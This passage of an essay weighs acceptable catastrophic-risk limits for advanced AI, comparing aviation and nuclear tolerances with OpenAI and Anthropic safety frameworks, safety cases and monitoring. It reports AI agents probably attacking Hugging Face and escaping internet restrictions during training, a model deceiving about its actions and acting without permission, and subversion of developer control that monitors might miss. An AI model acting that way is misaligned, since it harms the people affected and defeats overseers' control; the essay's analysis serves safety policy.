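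The optimist expected others to question whether developers would remove the cause or only treat the symptom. Suppose a fault causes 99 small failures for every catastrophe, in random order, so there is a 1% chance that the catastrophe comes first. If people always remove the cause after the first small failure, the total risk is 1%. But if one repair in ten only prevents the small failures and leaves the fault in place, the risk rises to about 11%, because those repairs also remove the warnings.

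The events of 2026 partly support the optimist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees trying a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. In September, another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot.

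*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut off frontier training from the live internet and has its strongest models search for ways out. Small failures did come first and led the company to change its practices, but fixing one gap didn't prevent the next failure. People could also detect these systems' misbehaviour. Developers would learn less from a system that could hide its faults, and its first visible failure might be catastrophic.

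### Steps that can be undone

If developers could undo nine out of ten failures, a 2% chance of failure would mean only a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. That is lower than the 1% chance they would have after a year's research, so keeping a step reversible can be worth more than studying it for longer.

It is much easier to decide while a step is still reversible, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release and hoped to train the same base model further. If OpenAI had already published the model's parameters, it could not have taken back the copies, and if the model had already helped to train its successor, it might have passed on these tendencies.

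For a seed AI, the step that needs the most protection is therefore when a new version starts work on the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help improve future models. Anthropic plans to try 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so 14 days allow about one such measurement and little time to act on the result. The longer wait would allow much more testing, but could still miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

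A ban would avoid the irreversible step. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Supporters of the ban don't trust a company to recognise when that is the case.

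In principle, developers can pay for damage that people can repair. thezvi would accept some harm from training experiments if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and the company did pay, but not if the experiments could wreck the internet. Developers can't compensate for a catastrophic failure, so the limit has to be on its probability.

### Tolerances in aviation, nuclear power and AI

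David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks AI laboratories should work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with redundant systems to catch human errors. Regulators of both industries use numerical limits. The target for aircraft software is about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with a hundred reactors could expect about one such accident per century.

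These limits are for accidents that humanity would survive. Suppose a plane crash kills 300 people. To keep expected deaths per hour the same as under the aviation target, the probability of an accident that would kill everyone alive could be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per year. Nobody proposes this as a standard for AI, and a seed AI might bring much larger benefits than a flight, but the comparison shows how lenient a 1% risk would be by aviation standards.

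AI developers mostly set limits on capability instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies meant to keep risk at an acceptable level. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, this requirement also applies during development. The framework gives no probability for what counts as sufficient. Company leaders make that judgment on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them.

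Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is largely a statistical matter, because the evidence comes from samples of tasks. Anthropic's threshold, two years of research progress in one year, is quantitative. But it measures the system's capability, and the chance of catastrophe also depends on the system's goals and the safeguards around it.

Risk reports address that chance more directly, but they usually express it in words. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was "low", a word that could describe either 0.01% or 2%. In the example above, a 2% risk would justify waiting a year for research, but a 0.01% risk would not, because halving it would prevent far less harm than the delay would cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the probability and the severity of harm, including harm from loss of control, but a probability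 estimate can't set a limit unless someone states the highest acceptable probability.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of requirement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding results, may continue. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

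卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team documents its case for alignment training, for containment and for live monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
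4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that might invalidate the case also triggers a pause.

The vetoes and the dissent make it harder for one optimistic manager to approve a run. But the guidelines set no maximum acceptable risk, so a leader with a veto still has to decide how much risk justifies using it. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A seed AI does much of its dangerous work while in use. thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that completing every item would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

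By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient". The company also engaged outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
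- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Together these claims form an argument from premises, but much of the evidence for them comes from samples. Test results and the record of internal use are statistical, so both can easily miss rare failures. The argument depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record is weak evidence if monitors would have missed an attempt. Nobody has derived that claim from a theory of how the models work, so even if all four claims hold up, they do not amount to a guarantee.

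| Rule | Main kind of support | Limit on the probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software target | Argument from design, backed by tests | About 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| US reactor benchmark | Plant model combined with measured failure rates | 10⁻⁴ core-damage accidents per reactor per year |
| AI capability thresholds | Statistical tests of ability | None |
| AI risk rated "low" | Expert judgement of tests and arguments | None |
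| OpenAI's training safety cases | Argument from premises, partly backed by samples | None |

Anthropic has described a bound on the probability of catastrophe as the ideal for a safety case, but considered a guarantee probably infeasible. Developers don't have such a bound today. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards at the end of November would again set limits on capability, partly through perplexity. Its first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how to pass the check.

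Competition can also loosen the standards that companies set for themselves. AiNews quotes a clause in which OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reckless rival can make it reasonable to go ahead sooner, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Because risks add up across versions, a numerical limit would also have to cover the whole series of decisions. If the total risk must stay below 1% over 35 versions, each version may carry a risk of only about 0.03%. None of the developers' rules described here sets a limit on total risk across versions.
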